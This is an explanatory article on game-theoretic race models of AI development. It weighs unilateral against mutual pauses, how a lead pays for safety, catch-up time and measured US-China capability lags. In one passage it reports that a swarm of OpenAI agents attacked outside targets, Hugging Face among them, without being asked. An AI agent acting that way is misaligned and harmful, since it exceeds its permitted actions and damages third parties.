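# Pausing AI development while competitors continue: what race models say

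## What does it mean to pause while others race?

A race model is a simplified mathematical description of several developers or countries competing to build powerful artificial intelligence. Economists have modeled races toward new technologies since about 1980, mostly to learn how rivalry changes research spending. Work on AI adds the danger that the research itself can cause a catastrophe, which would harm careful and careless competitors alike. These models help show what happens when competitors slow down, particularly when only one of them does.

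### The parts of a race model

Nearly every race model contains competitors, a prize for getting ahead, some trade-off between speed and safety, and a shared risk of catastrophe, but modelers specify these parts quite differently. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms in a race with no finish line. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the danger exists only when the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. Safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so a cautious firm waits for it to advance.

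*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between two countries, one ahead of the other, in which caution takes computing power as well as time. Capability is measured on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leading country divides its compute (chips, data centers and the electricity to run them) among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, it puts half into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months.

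Gan took that 18-month figure and several others from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He warns that his inputs describe a scenario and do not estimate real risks. His percentages are useful for comparing choices but of little use as forecasts.

### Kinds of pause

A pause is a halt to capability research for a set time, during which safety research and sales of existing products may continue. It is unilateral if one developer or country stops while every rival continues, partial if some competitors stop and others don't, and mutual if all of them stop. The label depends on who counts as a competitor. A law that stopped every American laboratory while Chinese ones carried on would be unilateral in a model of two countries and partial in a model of ten companies.

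In Gan's scenario, the main advantage of a mutual pause over a unilateral one is that it can last longer. A full-speed race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause for safety research lowers that to 29 percent if only the leader stops, and to 27 percent if both countries do. If the leader stops alone for more than 12 months, the follower overtakes it, but two countries that stop together can continue the pause. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent.

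The effect of a pause depends heavily on what the developer does with its idle chips. If it moves them all into safety research, the safety share of its compute rises from 5 to 55 percent, and under Gan's formulas safety learning runs a little more than twice as fast. A year of this multiplies the danger of each later model by roughly 0.1, and the total chance of catastrophe is 29 percent. If the developer stops safety research too and gives all its compute to customers, safety learning drops to half its usual pace, because Gan assumes that half of it needs no dedicated compute. The same year then multiplies later danger by only about 0.6, and the total chance of catastrophe is 71 percent.

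The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move resources out of it. Those resources could go into safety work or into wider use of existing AI. Either choice would slow the most dangerous research, but in Gan's scenario the risk differs by 42 percentage points between the two corresponding pauses.

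How much researchers learn from a month of safety research is a guess, though, and Gan keeps it constant at every level of capability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it has risen steeply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then, whereas they can learn a lot from today's. If he is right, the date of a pause could matter as much as its length.

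### Gap, lead and catch-up time

The leader is the competitor with the most capable systems, and the follower is the one behind it. If the leader is 6 points ahead on some scale of capability and both advance by 1 point a month, the capability gap is 6 points. The lead is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, which is 6 months. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop advancing before the follower caught up.

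If the follower did all its own research, it would catch up in 6 months, the length of the lead. But suppose that of the 1 point it gains each month at first, only 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 comes from diffusion, meaning progress that a follower gains from the leader's knowledge. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, since there is less left to learn from a leader that has stopped. The follower gains 0.6 points a month when it is 3 points behind, and a third of a point a month when it is 1 point behind. It catches up after about 12 months, twice the lead.

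Gan's scenario is similar, with a six-month lead, a 12-month catch-up time, and a follower that gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan inferred the 81 percent from the lead and the catch-up time that the AI Futures Project had proposed, rather than measuring it, so it is only as reliable as those two judgments.

### How the models count danger

Modelers usually express danger as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe over a year. The total is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

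Gan separates state hazard, which comes from running an existing model and builds up with every month of use, from step hazard, which comes from building a more capable one and builds up with every gain in capability. Step hazard arises because the new model may behave in ways its makers did not foresee. A pause stops step hazard at once, but state hazard continues at the level of the frozen model and falls only as safety knowledge grows. Gan assumes that each accounts for half of the danger at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh include only state hazard, so a firm that pauses after running ahead of safety remains in danger until safety catches up.

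A modeler also has to choose a closure rule, which determines what happens to everyone else when one competitor finishes. Under first-arrival closure, the first competitor to reach the end of the scale ends the danger from all the others, perhaps because it uses its AI to defend against theirs. Under independent closure, each competitor remains dangerous until it reaches the end itself. The 29 percent that Gan reports for a 12-month pause by the leader depends on first-arrival closure. Under independent closure, the same pause leaves 94 percent. Gan states that first-arrival closure is an assumption, not something his model shows.

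Finally, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In Gan's small game for studying agreements, two countries each get a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and its rival gets 3.2. Racing gives a country a higher payoff whatever the other does (3.2 against 2.5 if the other pauses, 1.0 against 0.6 if it races). Without some way to check on each other, both race and each gets 1.0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Not every race model has this structure, and Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which restraint is also an equilibrium.

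### Whose systems the risk comes from

Total risk is the risk from the leader's systems plus the risk from everyone else's. For the sum to work, one has to count the first catastrophe only and ask whose system caused it. Two separate 50 percent chances do not add up to certainty, but "the leader's system failed first" and "someone else's system failed first" do add up to "some system failed." Gan splits his totals in this way, under first-arrival closure and with the follower racing throughout:

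| What the leader does | Risk from the leader's systems | Risk from the follower's systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Pauses 12 months, compute to safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Pauses 12 months, compute to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% |

A lone pause directly changes only the danger from the leader's systems. It affects the danger from the follower's systems indirectly, by changing how much the follower can learn from the leader and how long it has to build its own safety knowledge. As a result, the follower's systems account for about a sixth of the danger in the race but about a third of what remains after the pause with safety research. The more the leader reduces the danger from its own systems, the larger the share of the remaining risk that it can't directly control.

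A developer that pauses alone gains safety knowledge, which makes every later model less dangerous. But its rivals keep moving, and the lead may pass to a less careful developer. In Gan's model, the follower builds safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. Even if the pausing developer stays ahead, a smaller lead allows less safety work later, when models are stronger. During the delay, more actors may also reach capabilities that are dangerous no matter who has them.

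### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies (later more than 1,300) signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They went to the government because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they accepted that competitive pressure keeps any single laboratory from slowing alone. Amodei's essay followed in September. He had come to favor a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging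 Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. "Pacing," as he uses the word, does not mean halting model training.

By early December the two appeals had led to voluntary steps and more proposals, but no law requiring a company to slow down. In September President Trump refused a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* attacked the idea, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 30 November Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the industry, and Washington had moved to set up an incident hotline with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator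 Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits the companies with letting evaluators in but finds that they have given less access than they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

Amodei now wants legislation. One of his proposals would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*) and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

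Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable." The first reason he lists is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. This is an argument against a unilateral pause, and it is much weaker against a mutual one. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply to both. Mowshowitz would like him to say outright whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party.

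## How does a lead pay for safety?

A leader that is far enough ahead can work more slowly and cautiously than its rival and still finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) worked out how much safety a lead of a given size allows. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report, a journal published it in 2016, and several later models build on it.

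In one race model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster. The race then ends, and the losers' systems pose no danger.

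A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Capability and safety share one scale, because the score subtracts one from the other. Suppose complete precautions would cost a team 10 months. A leader that is four months ahead then has a capability gap of 0.4. (The model itself contains no months. This is only a way to picture the numbers.)

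### The follower's choice

Suppose both teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower must choose a level just below s − Δ to finish first. Its AI would then work with probability about s − Δ, so it gets about s − Δ on average if it tries to win. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, or s(1 − e) on average.

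The follower therefore cuts corners if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. If the leader keeps s at or below Δ/e, the follower has no reason to cut corners. The leader's safety level is the smaller of Δ/e and 1, where 1 means complete precautions.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent risk of disaster. The follower could win only with a safety level just below 0.4, for a payoff just under 0.4, while losing would give it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5, which beats the 0.45 it would get from losing. The follower would then win the race, and the risk of disaster for everyone would rise to just over 50 percent.

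Armstrong and colleagues derive the same formula in a few lines. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives it as a special case of a more general model, in which the follower's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's (here 0.4).

The derivation uses only the follower's payoffs. All the teams in the original model have the same enmity, but if they differed, the follower's enmity would limit how cautious the leader could be. Fear of disaster alone wouldn't let a leader take full precautions, because the limit depends on how much risk the follower will accept to avoid losing.

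Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives disaster a separate cost, C, which can exceed the value of winning. Adding this cost to the derivation above changes the leader's safety from Δ/e to Δ(1 + C)/e. If a disaster is as bad as a win is good (C = 1), the lead needed for complete precautions falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the same effect as halving enmity. The leader could therefore take complete precautions with a smaller lead over a follower that took extinction seriously, even if that follower hated to lose.

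### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how dangerous a race is on average, before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. They draw each team's capability at random from a range and compare three situations: no team knows any capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2:

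| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Higher enmity never lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, because the top two tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Once everyone knows the gap, though, the nearest rival is the only other team that affects the leader's safety.

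In the model, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Either of these last two cases can be the riskier one. For example, if capability ranges only from 0 to 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 56 percent when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both capabilities are public.

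### Spending the lead on a pause

Armstrong and colleagues do not model a pause. One way to extend their model is to let the leader stop for a while, let the follower close part of the gap, and then have both teams choose their safety levels as before.

For a leader with a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, a pause that shrinks the gap by 0.1 lowers the safety level the leader can maintain from 0.8 to 0.6 and doubles the risk of disaster from 20 to 40 percent. The pause makes the world safer only if what researchers learn during it cuts that 40 percent risk by more than half.

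A leader with a gap of 0.7 is in a much better position. It already takes complete precautions, and it still can after losing 0.2 of its lead. Any lead beyond e is free to spend in this sense. Once the gap is down to 0.5, though, every further 0.1 adds 20 points of risk. In months, if complete precautions cost 10 months, the first leader is four months ahead and the second is seven, and five months is the point at which losing ground starts to matter. (How much lead a pause of a given length uses up is a separate question, which depends on how fast the follower catches up.)

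The model can show what a pause costs but not what it gains. Complete precautions remove all risk in it, however little anyone understands about AI, so safety knowledge has no role. The gain has to come from outside the model, and it matters who gets it. Suppose that lessons from the pause halve the danger at any given safety level below 1. If both teams kept the safety levels they would have chosen anyway, the risk would fall from 40 back to 20 percent, but they would not keep them:

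- **Only the leader can use the lessons.** Losing becomes less dangerous for the follower, because the leader's AI is now more likely to work. The follower is less tempted to cut corners, and the leader can raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.73. The risk of disaster is 13 percent, which is lower than before the pause.
- **Both teams can use them.** Cutting corners becomes less dangerous for the follower, so it is more tempted to try. The leader has to drop to 0.3, the level at which the follower can't overtake it even with no precautions at all. The risk is 35 percent, hardly better than with no lessons.

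If the leader keeps its safety lessons private, they need to cut the danger by only about a third for the pause to break even, which is less than if it shares them. These results assume that the follower will take any gamble that even slightly improves its average payoff, and that only the winner's AI is dangerous. Neither assumption is safe, and if the losers' AI can also cause disasters, sharing safety methods looks much better.

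### What if the stronger team can lose?

In a 2022 draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager object to two assumptions they call extreme. One is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. The other is that the winner is the only source of risk.

They replace the first with a probability of winning that grows with the difference in scores. A number they call decisiveness sets how quickly it grows. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 62 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and about 73 percent at 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model turns back into the original one, in which the team with the better score always wins.

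Solving their equations for the example above, with an enmity of 0.5, gives the following risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness | Gap of 0.4 (no pause) | Gap of 0.3 (after the pause) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 9% |
| 10 | 29% | 41% |
| No limit (the original model) | 20% | 40% |

The same pause adds 3 points of risk in a race where luck matters a lot and 20 points where it doesn't matter at all. When the outcome depends mostly on luck, cutting corners barely improves a team's chance of winning, so both teams are careful and the leader doesn't need much of a lead. The risk at a decisiveness of 10 is a little higher than in the original model because the follower, which is less careful, sometimes wins.

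Nobody knows how decisive the race to powerful AI is. In their draft, Emery and colleagues suggest that it would be more decisive if developers could get there by scaling up known methods with more computing power than if they still needed new ideas. They also think a race can become more or less decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US to forecast how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased its spending on the project. If AI follows the same pattern, a pause would harm the leader less early in the race than near the end.

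Uncertainty about who will win also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of a follower learning that it is far behind and giving up outweighs the danger of two close rivals learning that they are close.

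Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The US rushed to catch up, although the Soviet lead did not exist, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. With satellites, the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead, and the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 pushed the US into a race it had not treated as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. Still, they suggest that the follower's response to a pause would depend on how large it believes the leader's remaining lead is, and that belief may be quite wrong.

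To relax the second assumption, they let the loser's safety level count for up to half of the total. Each team then suffers less from its own carelessness and benefits less from its own care, and the race usually becomes more dangerous. When neither team knows any capability, enmity is 1 and both teams' safety levels count equally, their formula gives half the safety level of the original model, unless the teams were already taking complete precautions. A leader's precautions remove only some of the danger in this kind of race, so the leader also depends on the follower's care. If enmity is below 1, a follower with almost no chance of winning does best by taking complete precautions, because a safe loss is still worth something to it and extra speed gains it almost nothing. A large enough lead can therefore still make the race completely safe.

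### When being far behind is dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, finds cases where a larger lead is worse for safety, which never happens under the rule of Armstrong and colleagues. It models two states that each move up through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology at random intervals. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state at the top level can deploy safely. Below that level, the closer a version is to the limit of what the state knows, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

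A follower at the lowest level has no weaker version to fall back on, so it either waits or deploys at the limit of what it knows. It waits if it is so far behind that its technology would rarely work, or if it doesn't mind losing very much. But if its enmity is high and its technology is good enough to have a real chance, it deploys a version that it barely understands. In one example, this carries an 11 percent risk of disaster each time, against 1 percent for a state that has learned more and deploys equally powerful technology. Letting the follower catch up makes the race safer, since it can then compete without taking such a large risk.

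This matters for a lone pause because a pause lets the follower catch up. With moderate enmity, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, so a leader that gives up its lead raises the risk, as in the older model. With high enmity and a capable follower, giving up the lead lowers the risk. It would be a stretch to base a policy on these results, because the model has only three levels of knowledge and so compares a tie with a one-level gap and nothing in between. The paper also reports the least dangerous equilibrium whenever there are several. It suggests that reducing enmity may be better than trying to adjust the gap. In the model, more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

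They also study how the race changes with the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance, and find that safer technology can increase the total risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back from the most powerful version available to them if each use of it has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research brings this below about 17 percent, both use it at every stage of the race. Each use is then safer, but the states take the risk so much more often that the race as a whole becomes more dangerous. Once the states are using the most powerful version anyway, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. For a pause, this suggests that modest safety gains may mostly make everyone move faster, and that large gains are more valuable than their size suggests.

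### How well do the assumptions hold?

The original rule assumes that there is one winner and that winning settles everything. If a team that comes second can still build its own AI and do well, losing is less bad, enmity is lower, and a small lead allows more safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key question, and warns that fear of losing could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In this model, a follower that wrongly believes the race is winner-takes-all will cut corners on safety just as if it were right.

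Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation that their model ends when the first powerful AI arrives. If the race continued after that, a lead that allowed enough safety work on the first one would not cover the second.

Each team in the original model also chooses its safety level only once, and it can set that level as finely as it likes. Roussel and colleagues think that governments decide more coarsely, so their states either pause, with no risk, or race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win. A leader limited to those two options can't slow down just enough to use up its spare lead. Real developers fall between these cases, since they can delay a release by weeks or add a round of testing. They can also change their minds when a rival does something unexpected, which neither model allows.

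The most awkward assumption for studying a pause is that capability is fixed in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend it by arguing that races are short and that states can't increase their military budgets much during one. That is reasonable for comparing two rivals at full speed, but a pause changes the gap between them. The extension above takes the smaller gap as given, so it leaves out anything the follower might do while the leader is paused, such as using part of its gains to improve safety.

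People with a lead may not use it for safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

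In a later, exploratory analysis, players who were ahead tended to choose unsafe development less often and players who were behind chose it more often, as would be expected if a lead makes it easier to choose safety. The evidence is thin. The effect of being ahead applied when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates point slightly the other way, so a lead won by cutting corners did not seem to make people more careful. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas disasters in the race models hurt everyone.

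## How long can a leader stop before a rival catches up?

A paused leader loses ground at its follower's speed, so the cost of a pause depends on how the follower makes progress. In the simplest version of the two-country model by Gan, the follower's progress each month is

a + δ × (capability gap)

where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. Diffusion fades as the gap closes and stops if the follower takes the lead.

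The reason for giving diffusion such a large role comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Its forecasters think much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and from algorithms Americans discovered. They estimate that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

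### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by a + δ × gap. To find out when it reaches zero, add a/δ to the gap. The sum shrinks at a constant rate δ, because δ × (gap + a/δ) is exactly the follower's speed. Anything that shrinks at a constant rate δ takes ln(k)/δ months to fall to 1/k of its starting size, where ln is the natural logarithm. The follower draws level when only the a/δ is left. By then the sum has fallen to 1/(1 + u) of its starting size, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time T is therefore

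T = ln(1 + u)/δ

In the earlier example, the leader is 6 points ahead and the follower at first gains 1 point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, or about 13 percent a month, so T is about 12 months, as before. The follower makes up the first 3 points in less than four months but needs more than eight for the last 3, because there is less to copy as the gap shrinks.

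If the follower kept pace with the leader before the halt, the catch-up time is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times the lead, where u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research before the halt. The multiple is 1 if none of the follower's progress came from diffusion, about 1.4 if half did and about 2 if 80 percent did. A catch-up time much longer than the lead therefore suggests that the follower is slow at research on its own.

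Gan uses the formula in reverse to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. If the lead is six months and catching up takes 12 months, the share is about 80 percent. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead implies 94 percent and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent, so the AI Futures Project's own range for the lead leaves the follower's dependence on the leader quite uncertain. In Gan's full calibration, where research speeds up as compute grows and AI improves, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of progress at the start.

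This formula assumes that knowledge reaches rivals at a steady rate, which is a simplification. If a rival stole the leader's best model, the gap could close at once, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies' security is far from good enough to stop a nation state. It suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the US with a larger lead later. A leader that pauses but keeps selling its existing models also keeps giving rivals outputs to distill, and its safety research may contain ideas that help them build stronger models.

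### Followers that need less help

In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Research speed in his model grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would run at that speed. The 12-month figure depends on the follower being so weak.

Gan also models followers that copy less and do more of their own research. All of them start six months behind, and the third column below gives the compute that would produce their research speed.

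| Follower's progress from diffusion at the start | Speed of its own research (leader = 1) | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | about 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | about 18% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months |
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months |

The follower in the fourth row relies only on its own research. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a follower with half the leader's compute has what the leader had six months ago. It repeats the leader's progress six months later and catches up in exactly the length of the lead. The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader has now. It catches up in 4.4 months because it has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress.

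These figures are equivalents rather than chip counts, so a country with 18 percent of the leader's compute that used it less well would belong higher up the table. But if a follower has close to that share and uses it nearly as well, a leader that plans on having 12 months will be overtaken several months sooner than it expects.

Because compute keeps growing, catch-up time also depends on when the follower resumes, even if the gap stays the same. Suppose both countries pause and the follower later breaks the pause in secret. If it resumes after one year of pausing, it would need 8.6 months to catch up with the leader, which is still paused. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because more chips would speed up its research.

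### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader in the example slows to half speed, 0.5 points a month, instead of halting, the follower still advances by a full point a month at first. The gap therefore narrows, which weakens diffusion. The gap settles at 2.25 points, where the follower also advances by 0.5 points a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.3 from diffusion. The follower never overtakes, however long the leader keeps to half speed.

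A leader stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research speed. A slower leader is eventually overtaken unless it reaches the end of the scale first. In the example, the follower's own research speed is 0.2 points a month. A leader moving at 0.1 points a month loses its lead after about 16 months, only four months later than if it had stopped completely.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead and still lose much of its catch-up time. At half speed, that time eventually falls from 12 months to about seven. At 0.25 points a month, just above the threshold, it falls to less than two months. Such a leader would lose its lead if it stopped for several months to investigate a serious accident or to find out whether the follower was cheating on an agreement.

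In Gan's calibration, the leader can cut capability research from half of its compute to about 0.86 percent without ever being overtaken. The threshold is this low because the follower is weak and the model uses a square root, so the calculation is 0.13 squared times one half, which is a little under 0.9 percent. If the leader cuts its share to 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

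A leader right at the boundary takes 47 months to reach the top of the scale instead of 18, and the follower catches up just as the leader arrives. Larger research shares leave more room. The catch-up time never falls below 2.9 months with a 2.5 percent share, or below 4.5 months with a 5 percent share. Even in a full-speed race, the catch-up time dips from 12 months to 9.9 along the way.

### Being passed is different from losing

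A pause longer than the catch-up time gives the follower the lead, but the follower may still lose the race. In Gan's calibration, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower races loses the lead after 12 months. It restarts at month 36 and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6.

The leader's compute has kept doubling every six months, so it restarts with 64 times as much as before and does research eight times as fast at any given capability. It covers in 3.6 months what would have taken 18. The follower has had nobody ahead of it to copy since month 12. By Gan's equations, it is only about a fifth of the way up the scale when the leader restarts, and the leader passes it again within two months. By the same equations, the leader could wait almost 46 months and still finish first.

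I would not rely on this result when planning a pause, because it depends on the same weak follower. A follower with half the leader's compute that kept pace through its own research would reach the top at month 24, while the leader was still paused. The result also assumes that the leader's compute grows as fast during a three-year pause as it would in a race. Gan lists this among his model's limits, because a pause could change how much companies want to invest.

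Whether a temporary lead matters depends on what a country can do with it. In his analysis of agreements, Gan assumes that a leader loses its strategic position when it is overtaken. He notes that this makes sense only if a lead is valuable before anyone reaches the top, for example because a country can use its better systems in the meantime. If only finishing first matters, the follower in his calibration gains nothing decisive from leading for about two years.

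### How far behind are real followers?

Gan's six-month lead is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Several organizations have tried to measure the real lead by estimating how long ago the best American or closed models were as good as the follower's best model is now.

The broadest comparison of Chinese and American models comes from the research organization Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standardized tests for AI, into a single index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed on this index by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

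The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, in April 2026. It used benchmarks from five equally weighted fields, including cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics. It then estimated task difficulty and model ability together, much as examiners do with exam questions and students. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

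Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This gap roughly matches the one between China and the US, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models' average lag since January at four months, up from three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

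The four-month lag is short partly because Epoch counted catching up generously. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's, the lag grew to six months.

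*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the gap in cybersecurity alone. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to 10 months.

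The lag may have stopped shrinking. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. If distillation passes on some skills better than others, a model with a single rate of diffusion is too simple. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber index.

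### What the measured lags can't settle

Some of the disagreement comes from how the lead is calculated. Companies release models in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that counting from the model just above the follower makes the estimate too short, while counting from the one just below makes it too long. The alternative scaling01 prefers is to draw smooth trend lines through both sets of models and measure the distance between them, as CAISI does.

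The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight, about the same as CAISI's, which draws partly on non-public tests. The private results could exaggerate the gap a little, because outside companies often run the open models for these tests and may run them badly.

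All of these estimates also cover only models that evaluators could test. Epoch notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, which would make the true gap larger. The estimates describe 2026, whereas the six-month lead in Gan's calibration applies when the leader's AI can already automate the engineering side of machine learning. A leader with that advantage might pull away before any pause began.

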